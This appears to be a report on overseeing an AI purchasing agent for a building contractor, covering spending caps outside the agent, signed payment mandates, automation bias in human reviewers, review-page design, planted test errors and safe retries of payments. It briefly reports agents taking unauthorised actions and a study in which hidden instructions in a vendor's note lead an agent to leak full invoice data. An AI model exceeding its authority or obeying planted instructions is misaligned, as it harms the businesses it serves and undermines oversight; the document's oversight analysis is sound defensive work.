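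The average loss is €4,000 whether or not the errors are independent. If they are, the contractor would usually lose one payment or none, but if all forty payments depend on the same email, there is a 2% chance of losing the whole €200,000. The formula should therefore cover everything that follows from one event together. One review of all forty payments costs €120 and is worth €2,400, whereas reviewing each payment separately would cost more than it is worth.

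The formula also compares averages, which is a bad way to judge a loss that would close the company. Suppose a vendor claims that its agent makes a wrong payment only once in 100,000. Reviewing a €1,080,000 payment would then cost €20 and prevent an average loss of €6.48, so under the formula the payment would go through without review. The contractor would save an average of €13.52 but risk bankruptcy. The contractor also has no way to check the vendor's claim, which would take about 300,000 runs without a wrong payment.

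The contractor therefore needs hard caps as well, based on what it can afford to lose. If losing €30,000 in one month would leave it unable to pay its crews, the agent's total authority for the month should be lower than that, however good the agent's record is.

### Limits outside the agent

An authority limit restricts what the agent may commit, and software outside the agent enforces it. An instruction to the agent doesn't count, because the agent can lose or misread it, as Summer Yue's email agent did. Software-enforced budgets also steadied agents' orders in the Beer Game.

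For limits on the agent's actions to work, the agent must have no bank login and no direct access to the ordering system. Instead, it submits a request with fixed fields for the payee, the amount, the purpose and the event that caused it. A separate program compares those fields with the limits, then carries out the request, holds it for approval or rejects it. The program ignores the agent's reasons, so a persuasive explanation can't change the result.

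Accounts staff keep a list of approved suppliers and their bank details, and the program refuses to pay any other account. This blocks payments to the fraudster's new account number but doesn't prevent the switch to supplier B, which was already on the list.

The program needs a cap on the total as well as on each payment, or the forty payments will all pass. It should count a commitment when the agent makes it, not when the money is paid. On the night the agent switched suppliers, a program that counted only payments would have recorded €108,000 of the €288,000 and missed supplier A's cancellation fee.

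The agent can also exceed its weekly limit if two requests arrive at once. Suppose €5,000 is left and each request is for €4,000. If the program checks both before subtracting either, it will approve €8,000. It should reserve the money for the first request before it checks the second.

An approval should cover exact terms and expire when those terms change. If the project manager agrees to move the crane because the chance of closure is 75%, the approval should end when the next forecast arrives. Otherwise the agent could use it two days later, after the storm has turned out to sea. The agent's general authority should also expire, perhaps at the end of each project stage, so that someone has to decide whether to renew it.

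Companies have long had one person propose a purchase and another release the money, because a dishonest employee who did both could invent a supplier and pay it. The same separation works for an agent. If it recommends supplier B, it shouldn't also be able to edit B's bank details or release the deposit. A second agent built on the same language model is a poor substitute for a person here, as was the case with the manager agent in Anthropic's shop.

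The contractor can easily test these limits by submitting a request €1 above each cap, and another to a payee that isn't on the list, and confirming that the program stops them. The contractor should repeat these tests after every software update.

### Options agreed before the storm season

Approving a change at night is hard largely because the approver has to judge the price, the supplier and the contract terms all at once. The contractor can settle most of these in advance by buying an option, which is the right to later do something on fixed terms.

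Suppose the crane company offers, months ahead, the right to move the booking for the usual €10,000 fee with one day's notice instead of five. A day ahead, the contractor will know almost for certain whether the port is going to close, so it can move the booking only if needed. With a 40% chance of closure, this costs €26,800 on average (40% of €67,000), compared with €46,800 for keeping the booking regardless. The right is therefore worth up to €20,000 once a warning like this one has appeared.

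The contractor has to buy the option before it knows whether there will be a warning, because once the forecast is out, the crane company can charge more and other contractors will want the same slots. If the contractor expects a warning on one project in five, it should pay no more than €4,000 for the option.

Options aren't always worth having. An option on supplier B's steel would be useless at these prices, even if supplier A waived its cancellation fee, because B's steel costs €180,000 more and the storm costs only €67,000 if the contractor moves the crane.

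Once the terms are settled, the agent only has to decide whether to use the option, and the project manager can approve that decision in advance. The approval might read: "Until 30 September, the agent may move the crane once, for a fee of up to €10,000, if the chance of closure is above 57% and the port or the ship's position supports this." The contract should specify how the contractor uses the option and the deadline for doing so, including the hour and time zone, so that a correct decision doesn't arrive too late.

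### Payments that carry a signed mandate

Payment companies are building the same idea into their systems through mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised. The signature is a code computed from the record's text, so it no longer matches if anyone changes the text afterwards.

The best-documented scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed and is donating to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google to work with AP2, and the Alliance plans to review and develop both.

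AP2 uses one mandate for the goods and another for the payment. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains the user's constraints, such as a budget and the permitted means of payment. A closed mandate authorises one amount for one finalised purchase.

A user who is present sees and approves the final purchase. Otherwise, the user approves the constraints beforehand, and the agent later assembles and approves the closed mandates itself. Under the AP2 specification, whoever checks a mandate always receives the closed version, and the merchant's payment processor must return a signed receipt whether it accepts or rejects the payment.

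Proof, a company that sells identity checks, launched a related protocol called x401 in October 2026. The user approves the terms on their own device, and according to Proof, the resulting signature becomes invalid if the agent changes the amount or the recipient.

Signed mandates make it harder for an agent to pay more than the user allowed. They also preserve evidence of what the user approved, which the contractor would need in a dispute with its bank or the agent's provider. But a validly signed mandate can still allow a bad purchase. If the project manager signs an open mandate to "secure steel on time, up to €1,200,000", that mandate covers the disastrous order to supplier B.

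Mandates also cover only some of the commitments the cold store's agent can make. A cancellation notice isn't a payment, so the agent could incur supplier A's €180,000 fee without a mandate. Supplier B probably wants its deposit by bank transfer, and the AP2 documentation lists real-time bank transfers as a later addition. A contractor that lets an agent make several purchases under one open mandate should find out who tracks the total spent.

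According to Fortune (2026), Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases individually at first, after the agent notifies them. Mastercard is going further for businesses, and gives the example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy web services and advertising for a launch. These are small purchases on standard terms, unlike a steel contract.

### The JPMorgan and Hyundai Card trial

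In the simulated currency trial that JPMorgan and Hyundai Card reported in November 2026, software limits determined whether an agent's payment could go ahead. Singh's article *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* bases its account of the trial on CNBC's report and Hyundai Card's announcement.

According to *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas*, an Argentine account from iProUP, the companies simulated a business with subsidiaries in London and Frankfurt. Whenever the Frankfurt account fell below €4.5 million, Hyundai Card's agent had to top it up with pounds from London. It requested quotes from three banks, two of them simulated, and chose the best offer for up to €800,000. It then instructed an agent at Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain business, to exchange and transfer the money.

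Before acting, Kinexys's system checked the first agent's identity and authority. Requests within the limits went through automatically, and the system either rejected the others or sent them to a person. In the demonstration, it blocked a trade that would have left too few pounds in the London account.

That blocked trade is the most useful result for a contractor because it shows that a limit can work on an account balance as well as on the size of a payment. But one blocked trade in a scripted demonstration is too little to estimate an error rate. The limits would also have allowed a bad trade that broke none of them, such as one based on a wrong balance for the Frankfurt account.

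The trial also provides little evidence about the agents' judgment, because topping up an account at a fixed level and picking the best of three quotes don't require a language model. J.P. Morgan had already used predefined instructions to automate currency payments between BMW's accounts in Frankfurt and New York on the same network.

The two sides were also less separate than they sound. Hyundai Card designed the scenarios and the permissions, but Kinexys built both companies' agents and the system that checked them. If Kinexys had misunderstood a rule, it could have built the same mistake into both an agent and the checking system.

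Wee Kee Toh, who leads research at Kinexys, told CNBC that the technology was "really not the biggest hurdle" and cited accountability and the risks of running without direct oversight. JPMorgan has given no date for a commercial service.

JPMorgan treats unknown agents differently. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the bank blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them. In October, several big US banks decided that outside agents may see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). JPMorgan's two policies are consistent because the bank could check who the agent was and what it had authority to do in the trial, but can't check either from a shared login or card number.

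### How much autonomy to allow

Wider autonomy is easy to justify for small purchases. Suppose the agent places 500 orders a month, each with €300 at risk. Reviewing them all would cost €10,000 and prevent about €1,800 of losses. The project manager would also spend about as long on each order as on a decision worth a hundred times more.

Waiting for approval can be expensive in an emergency. Suppose the chance of closure jumps to 90% at 22:00, and the crane company's notice deadline is midnight. Keeping the booking now costs €105,300 on average and moving the crane costs €67,000, so missing the deadline loses €38,300 on average. If there is an even chance that the project manager is asleep, requiring approval costs an average of €19,150, while the review is worth €242. Even if the agent were wrong one time in five during storms, the review would be worth only about €2,400.

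Treasury Today's *A glimpse into agentic treasury future* (2026) describes a J.P. Morgan white paper that imagines a company's finance department in 2032. The treasurer takes nine seconds to approve a currency trade because it falls within limits the company has already set. Another recommendation is to draw on the company's credit because there is a 12% chance of breaching a loan condition. The finance chief distrusts it and leaves it for a weekly committee. If the trade was within the limits, it could have run without approval. The credit decision may deserve more thought, but a week's delay could be costly if the warning is right, and the scenario does not estimate that cost.

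But there is very little evidence that agents handle large commitments well without review. The JPMorgan trial used simulated money. BNY, another large US bank, ran a pilot with Microsoft in which agents negotiated the price of a US Treasury bill, but only within predefined limits. PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*, which describes the pilot, also cites a survey in which 47% of finance chiefs would give agents no access to treasury management. The survey measures finance chiefs' caution more than the actual danger, though they are the ones who would have to explain a loss.

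Reports of harm are hard to interpret. Axios reported that some outside agents appeared to exceed bank customers' instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). iProUP reports that AvePoint surveyed 750 technology leaders and found that 88.4% of organisations had suffered a security breach linked to AI agents in the past year.

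AvePoint found that 34% of the companies reporting incidents had an agent take unauthorised actions, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *JP Morgan* (2026). CryptoPotato instead described the 34% as a share of breaches. Combined with the share of companies that reported incidents, the first version suggests that an agent acted without authority at about 30% of all the organisations surveyed. But the survey wasn't limited to payments, and AvePoint sells controls for this problem.

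A good record can also mislead. An agent may place hundreds of correct orders for bolts in calm weather, but that is very little evidence of how it will handle its first storm, when its data is unusual, other buyers are competing for the same steel and a fraudster has an obvious cover story.

I think the emergency argument justifies letting the agent move the crane without approval, but not letting it switch steel suppliers. If the agent moves the crane by mistake, the contractor wastes €20,200 on average, which is less than it would lose by missing the deadline in a real storm. Switching to supplier B wouldn't be worthwhile whatever the weather, so the contractor loses nothing by having the agent wait for approval.

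The contractor can therefore choose, for each action, what the agent does if nobody answers. For the crane, the agent calls the project manager and then a deputy, and moves the booking at 23:45 unless one of them has refused. For the steel, the agent does not act unless someone approves. Anyone who is awake can still review both actions, and if everyone is asleep, the agent can only move the crane booking once.

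The contractor can widen the agent's authority later, one kind of action at a time. After about 150 small orders without a serious mistake, the contractor can reasonably assume a 2% error rate on such orders. After 300, it can assume 1%, and under the formula it could raise the limit for a single order from €1,500 to about €3,300. The weekly total should rise only if the contractor can afford to lose more in a week.

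## Making human review catch errors

The rule for deciding which actions need approval assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of the agent's errors. In recent experiments, catch rates ranged from 13.6% to 82%, depending on the kind of error and what the reviewer could see. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a €20 review with a 13.6% catch rate pays for itself only when an error would cost more than about €7,400, compared with about €1,700 at a 60% catch rate. The contractor therefore needs to know why reviewers miss errors and what share its own reviewers catch.

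### Why people approve wrong requests

People sometimes show automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

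A pathology experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. Twenty-nine of those switches corrected a mistake. The other 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The rate would be higher among only the cases where the AI was wrong. Forming a view first may have protected these experts, although the two experiments differ too much to prove it. For its largest decisions, the contractor could try this with little effort by asking the reviewer to write down what they would do before the software shows the agent's recommendation.

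People also approve from habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

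Some users stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users let the coding agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions when they were new, and in over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching can work for code, because a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but it would work badly for the cancellation notice to supplier A, which creates a €180,000 debt as soon as it arrives.

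Reviewers often lack the facts they need to disagree. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do (some cases involved both). Because the paper examined only reports of damage, these figures can't show how often review fails.

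Reviewers' knowledge of the rules matters as much as the information they have. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that didn't fit the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, though the bonus was only £0.75.

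Someone reviewing a purchase would probably notice €1,800,000 in place of €1,080,000. They would find it much harder to notice that the agent had interpreted "on time" as forbidding late delivery, when the contract only charges for late days.

Checking more doesn't help if the checks are the wrong ones. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't detect. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

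In 65 of the 71 cases, they ran checks beyond the required test, but in 23 cases these checks were only generic, such as running the supplied example again. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it. When the cold store's agent switched suppliers, a reviewer could have confirmed the price, the deposit and the bank account without checking for the actual mistake.

Time pressure makes these problems worse, though not always by causing more errors. In the pathology experiment, experts under time pressure gave in to wrong advice about as often as before, but their estimates ended up further from the truth. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect.

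### What carries over to purchasing

Hardly any of this evidence comes from people who buy steel or book cranes. A contractor can't test a cancellation notice by sending it, the way a programmer can test code by running it. Coding agents may also ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. The cold store's agent might ask a few times a week, so its reviewers have less chance to form bad habits until a storm arrives.

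In the medical studies, a radiologist sees the mammogram as well as the AI's suggestion, but a project manager may see only the agent's account of the forecast. This could make deference worse in purchasing. However, project managers are responsible for the money, which could make them less deferential. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies of specialists doing tasks from their own work showed much weaker automation bias, or none. Many of the studies that found stronger effects used online workers with no stake in the result, as Beck and colleagues did.

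The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The failures are therefore likely to occur in purchasing too, but a contractor can't take the rates from these studies and has to measure its own.

### The review page

An approval prompt for the crane might say only "Move crane booking, fee €10,000. Approve?" That would be accurate but would leave out €57,000 of the cost. The page below fits on one screen and assumes that the chance of closure has risen to 75% on the day the crane company's notice deadline expires.

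| Item | Request to move the crane, Thursday 16:00 |
|---|---|
| Instruction to the agent | "Minimise the total cost of the project." |
| Event | The port closes, which delays the steel by ten days. Chance: 75% |
| Source | Forecast, 15:00: "75% chance that the port closes on Monday." The ship is still two days from port |
| What changes | The crane and the frame move back ten days, crews start other work early, and the building finishes three days late |
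| Total new cost | €67,000: crane fee €10,000, early crews €12,000, late days €45,000 |
| What cannot be undone | The €10,000 fee. Moving back costs another €10,000 and is possible only if the old slot is still free |
| If we do nothing | €0 if the port stays open and €117,000 if it closes, or €87,750 on average |
| What would change the answer | A chance of closure below 57% |
| Not confirmed | Supplier A has not replied since Tuesday |
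| Deadline | 23:45 today. The next forecast arrives at 06:00 tomorrow, too late to help |
| If nobody answers | The agent moves the crane at 23:45 |

This row shows the source's words beside the agent's reading so that the reviewer can compare them. If the agent had misread a 90% chance of gales as a 90% chance of closure, the reviewer would see the mistake in seconds. The 57% threshold is useful because the reviewer only has to judge whether the true figure could plausibly be below 57%, not whether 75% is exactly right.

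Ordinary software should fill in the amounts, dates and payee on the approval page from the request it will carry out. If the agent writes the page, the reviewer may approve a description that doesn't match the action. The page also hides the agent's argument for its choice unless the reviewer opens it.

Some experimental evidence supports this kind of page. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

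They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in email, document and procurement scenarios. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
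| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The added benefit of the organised page over the log is less certain. After statistical adjustment, it could plausibly be anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Even with the organised page, which was the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved seven of 30 requests with either the page or the log.

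A clearer display of an agent's work can make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each of 12 people, with an agent that browses the web. In the first, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. In the second, people found the most errors with a summary of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, while a flowchart of the agent's steps helped least. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

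In the final study, people using an improved display found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but a contractor still shouldn't take fast, confident approvals as a sign that its review page works.

Rejecting a request should be as easy as approving it. When Beck and colleagues required people to enter the right figure after marking one as wrong, people marked fewer figures as wrong. They also marked fewer correct figures as wrong, so overall accuracy didn't suffer. For a contractor, the risk is that a tired reviewer will approve a bad plan because rejecting it would mean designing a better one.

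### Sixty requests in a storm

Suppose a storm produces sixty requests in one day and each takes 15 minutes to review properly. That is 15 hours of work. Two reviewers can finish in an eight-hour day with half an hour each to spare, but one can review only 32 requests, leaving 28 unread.

Two reviewers are enough only if the requests arrive early in the day. If 40 arrive at 14:00 and both reviewers go home at 17:00, they can read 24, and the other 16 wait overnight.

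A single reviewer's results depend heavily on which 32 requests they read. The invented mix below uses the same 2% error rate and 60% catch rate as before.

| Size of request | Number | Loss if it is wrong | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | €100,000 | €1,200 |
| Medium | 14 | €12,000 | €144 |
| Small | 40 | €2,000 | €24 |

Reading all sixty requests would prevent an average of €10,176 in losses. A reviewer who starts with the largest requests prevents €9,504, or 93% of that, and leaves only small requests unread. A reviewer who reads requests in order of arrival prevents about €5,400.

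Reading all sixty requests at eight minutes each would prevent only €5,088 if the hurry halved the catch rate. It beats reading 32 properly only if the catch rate stays above 56%, which seems optimistic given how quickly people in Anthropic's test stopped noticing dangerous commands. Deadlines can also change the order, since a medium request that expires in an hour may have to come before a large one that can wait until tomorrow.

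The contractor then has to decide what happens to requests nobody reads. The software can hold them, carry them out, or take a safe interim step that keeps the choice open.

| Unread request | If the software holds it | If the software carries it out | Interim step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to supplier B | Loses nothing | Could waste €313,200 | Ask B to extend its quote, and leave A's order alone |
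| Move the crane, with a 90% chance of closure and a midnight deadline | Loses €38,300 on average | Could waste €20,200 | Pay to keep both slots until morning |
| Bring crews in early | May lose a day of early work, worth €15,000 | Could waste €12,000 | Ask the crews to stand by |

Holding the request is right for the steel, but for the crane it is better to carry the request out. Paying to delay the crane decision may be better still, depending on the price. Suppose the crane company would keep both slots until morning for €1,000, when a reviewer could check the request for another €20. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors and an error wastes €20,200, the delay is worth buying only if the agent is wrong more than about 8% of the time (€1,020 ÷ €12,120). After thousands of calm days without an error, the contractor might assume a lower error rate. In a storm, after only 30 error-free tests,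 it can't rule out a 10% error rate and should pay the €1,000.

An interim step must be safe to take without review. The agent should use a fixed template to ask supplier B for more time, because if it writes freely, it might accept the offer instead of asking to extend it.

Letting every unread request go ahead after a few hours would be dangerous. A fraudster could fill the queue by sending the agent dozens of plausible emails, then wait for a false invoice to be approved automatically. The software should hold each unread request unless the contractor has chosen a different outcome for that action in advance.

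### Reviewing linked changes together

Sixty requests rarely come from sixty separate decisions. If the agent moves the crane, it may also ask to rebook lorries, change crew dates and tell the client about the delay. Suppose forty of the sixty requests come from four decisions, ten from each, and the reviewer checks each group of ten together. Each group might take 45 minutes, so all four would take three hours. The other twenty requests take five hours, so one reviewer can finish in a day.

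Grouping changes can also reveal errors that reviewers miss when they see each change separately. A reviewer who saw the cancellation of A, the order to B and the deposit together would have seen that they cost €360,000 to avoid a loss of at most €117,000.

People seem to engage more with whole plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents and only 3% of permission requests. Some of that gap must come from taste, since a user can dislike a plan that contains no error.

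A group of actions submitted for approval should list each action, its amount and the event that prompted it, and the approval should cover only that list. The reviewer also needs to be able to remove one action and see which others depend on it. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds one bad action has to approve or reject the whole group.

The review has to come before the first action in the group. *When Should Users Check* (2025) reports that most current agents work from start to finish and users inspect only the final result. That is tolerable for a draft report, but it is too late to stop an order from being cancelled. Grouping also concentrates the risk, because if the reviewer misses one misreading of the forecast, ten actions go ahead. The contractor should use some of the time it saves to check the event at the top of the page.

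### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The contractor can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding test requests that it knows are wrong. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The approval software marks each test so that approving it can never place an order or make a payment, and hides the mark from the reviewer. After the decision, the software shows the reviewer that the request was a test and what was wrong with it.

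If reviewers reject 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they reject 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A small contractor will need months to plant 100 errors without overloading its reviewers, so its early figures will be rough.

The kind of error planted in a review test matters more than the number. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of simple errors and 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules, so a contractor that plants only mistyped amounts will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Better tests copy mistakes the agent has made in replay, such as reading shorter port hours as a closure or "on time" as a ban on late days. Some of the planted errors should be placed at the end of a long queue, when reviewers are tired.

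The contractor can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers reject six real errors in a quarter and their catch rate is 60%, the agent probably made about ten errors, and about four went ahead. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Tests may also improve the reviewers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their results. Practice could explain some of the improvement. An obvious defect also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The last result comes from only six people, so it supports testing reviewers regularly but doesn't show how often.

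During a real storm, the contractor should stop planting errors, because each one takes up 15 minutes that a reviewer could spend on a genuine request. A timed drill with sixty old requests can measure the same thing on a quiet day, when reviewers have time to spare. The results shouldn't affect anyone's pay or promotion, or reviewers may protect their scores by rejecting everything unusual. The contractor can check for this by also measuring how many sound requests they reject.

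### Sampling afterwards

Actions below the approval limit never reach a reviewer, so somebody has to check a sample of them later. Suppose the agent places 500 small orders a month and 2% are wrong. A random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong order, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The sample should be random so that nobody can predict which orders will go unchecked. The contractor can also check the largest orders and any from a new supplier.

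The auditor should compare each order with evidence from outside the agent, such as the delivery record or the bank statement. The agent's own log can be wrong, as it was about the number of items in the shopping cart. The contractor should also have a second person review some of the approved requests without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

Sampling finds errors after the money has been spent. It is useful because it improves the contractor's estimate of the agent's error rate, and that estimate determines the approval limits.

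### Automatic checks

Software can examine every request without getting tired. The simplest anomaly checks compare a request with the company's records and flag, for example, a quantity far above earlier orders, a second invoice for the same delivery or a recent change of bank details. The cold store also needs a check that compares the cost of each proposed remedy with the greatest loss it could prevent. Only this check would have flagged the switch to supplier B.

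More elaborate checks use a language model. In Anthropic's test, its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Together, they would have caught 89.6%, so human review added almost nothing. Anthropic published these figures about its own product to explain why it was making automatic review the default. Dangerous commands may also have seemed less alarming to the testers in a test environment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

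That check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. An overpriced but genuine order for steel is harmful only because it isn't what the contractor wanted, so the check needs the contractor's instructions to catch it. Hossain and colleagues tested this with software that tracks where each file came from and compares each action with the user's original restrictions. It detected 107 of 120 violations. Without that comparison, it caught 30 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and false alarms tripled.

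False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. In a test where half the actions were violations, the full version wrongly flagged five of 120 legitimate actions, or about 4%, and nearly every alert was correct. If it examined 1,000 purchase requests of which 20 were wrong, at the same rates it would flag 18 of the wrong ones and 41 sound ones, so about seven in ten alerts would be false. Reviewers who see mostly false alerts will start dismissing them, and the contractor's requests will again be approved out of habit. The contractor should plant errors among the alerts as well.

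A check can also lack the data it needs. When Hossain and colleagues withheld some of the records, their software found fewer violations. When the software blocked every case it couldn't resolve, the share of legitimate tasks that finished fell to 76.7%. Those unresolved cases are worth sending to a reviewer, provided the review page shows which record is missing.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

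Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the article names explicitly), interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 will require organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

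Most re-planning agents probably fall outside these rules. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its use appears on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and the safe running of critical infrastructure. The list doesn't include ordering steel or moving a crane, but it does include assigning work to individuals according to their past behaviour and monitoring their performance, so an agent that does either for a crew could be covered. A contractor should take legal advice before extending its planning agent to staffing.

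The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

Article 14 of the AI Act sets a modest requirement when it calls for awareness of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the bias is hard to combat because technical, psychological, social and normative factors all contribute to it and can interact. A provider might meet this requirement with an on-screen warning, which a reviewer on the fiftieth request of the day would probably not read.

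## Stopping and undoing a wrong change

Some wrong changes will get past both the limits and the reviewers, and the contractor then has to undo them. It first has to find out what the agent did, and sometimes the agent's own records aren't enough to establish that.

### When no confirmation arrives

At 22:07 the agent instructs the bank to pay supplier B's €108,000 deposit. The connection drops before the bank replies. The agent assumes the payment failed and sends the instruction again, and the bank pays B twice.

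The bank might not have replied because it never received the instruction, because it paid and its reply got lost, or because the instruction was still waiting in a queue. Sending the instruction again is right in the first case but pays twice in the other two. A more capable model would make the same mistake if it guessed, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the three cases.

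#### Request identifiers

The best protection against duplicates is a request identifier (also called an idempotency key), a unique code sent with a payment or order so that the receiver can ignore a repeat. Before first trying to pay the deposit, the contractor's software creates a code and saves it with the payee and the amount. The bank stores the code when it accepts the payment. If the same code arrives again, the bank returns the result of the first payment and sends no more money.

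This works only if every attempt carries the same code. An agent that writes a new code for each attempt, or forgets the old one after a crash, has no protection. Ordinary software should therefore create the code and attach it to the intended payment ("supplier B, deposit"), and the agent should not be able to change it.

Codes also expire. If the bank keeps them for 24 hours and the agent retries the payment after a weekend, the bank will treat the repeat as a new payment.

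Some requests are harmless to repeat even without a code. "Move the crane to 24 June" leaves the booking on 24 June however many times the crane company receives it. "Move the crane back ten days" moves the booking twenty days if the company receives it twice. The contractor can avoid much of the risk from repeated requests by having its templates state the final result instead of the change.

#### Checking the receiver's records

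If the bank doesn't support identifiers, the agent can look for the payment in the bank's records before trying again. But the payment may not appear there yet, either because it is still in the queue or because the records take a few minutes to update.

The agent therefore needs to know how long both delays can last. Suppose the bank guarantees that it either carries out an instruction within ten minutes or drops it, and that a payment appears in its records within five minutes of being made. If the agent sends an instruction at 22:07, it has to wait until 22:22, because a payment missing from the records before then could still appear. If there is no payment at 22:22, the agent can safely send the instruction again.

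#### When the receiver supports neither

A small supplier that takes orders by email may offer no identifiers and no records to check. The agent should then mark the outcome as unknown, leave the request alone and ask a person to phone the supplier. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds this rule into the software that runs an agent, which saves each intended action before sending it. If the system crashes before an answer arrives, the action stays "unknown" after the restart, and the software never simply sends it again.

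Until somebody settles the question, the €108,000 should count as paid against the contractor's spending limits. Other work can continue if it doesn't depend on the answer. Waiting until morning to pay a deposit usually does little harm, but a second €108,000 payment may take weeks to recover. Whether the bank or supplier B has to return it depends on the agreements described earlier.

### Evidence-Guided Recovery

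The most detailed tests of this problem are in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's controller keeps a list of every version of events that fits the evidence so far. It blocks any action that would do harm in even one version, however unlikely, and reports a job as finished only if it is finished in all of them.

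For the deposit, the list starts with three versions of what happened: the instruction never arrived, the bank has paid, or the instruction is still in the queue. The controller checks the bank's records at 22:10 and finds no payment. The payment could still be in the queue or too recent to appear, so the controller blocks a second attempt and waits. At 22:22 the records still show no payment. The only version that fits is that the instruction never arrived, so the controller sends it again.

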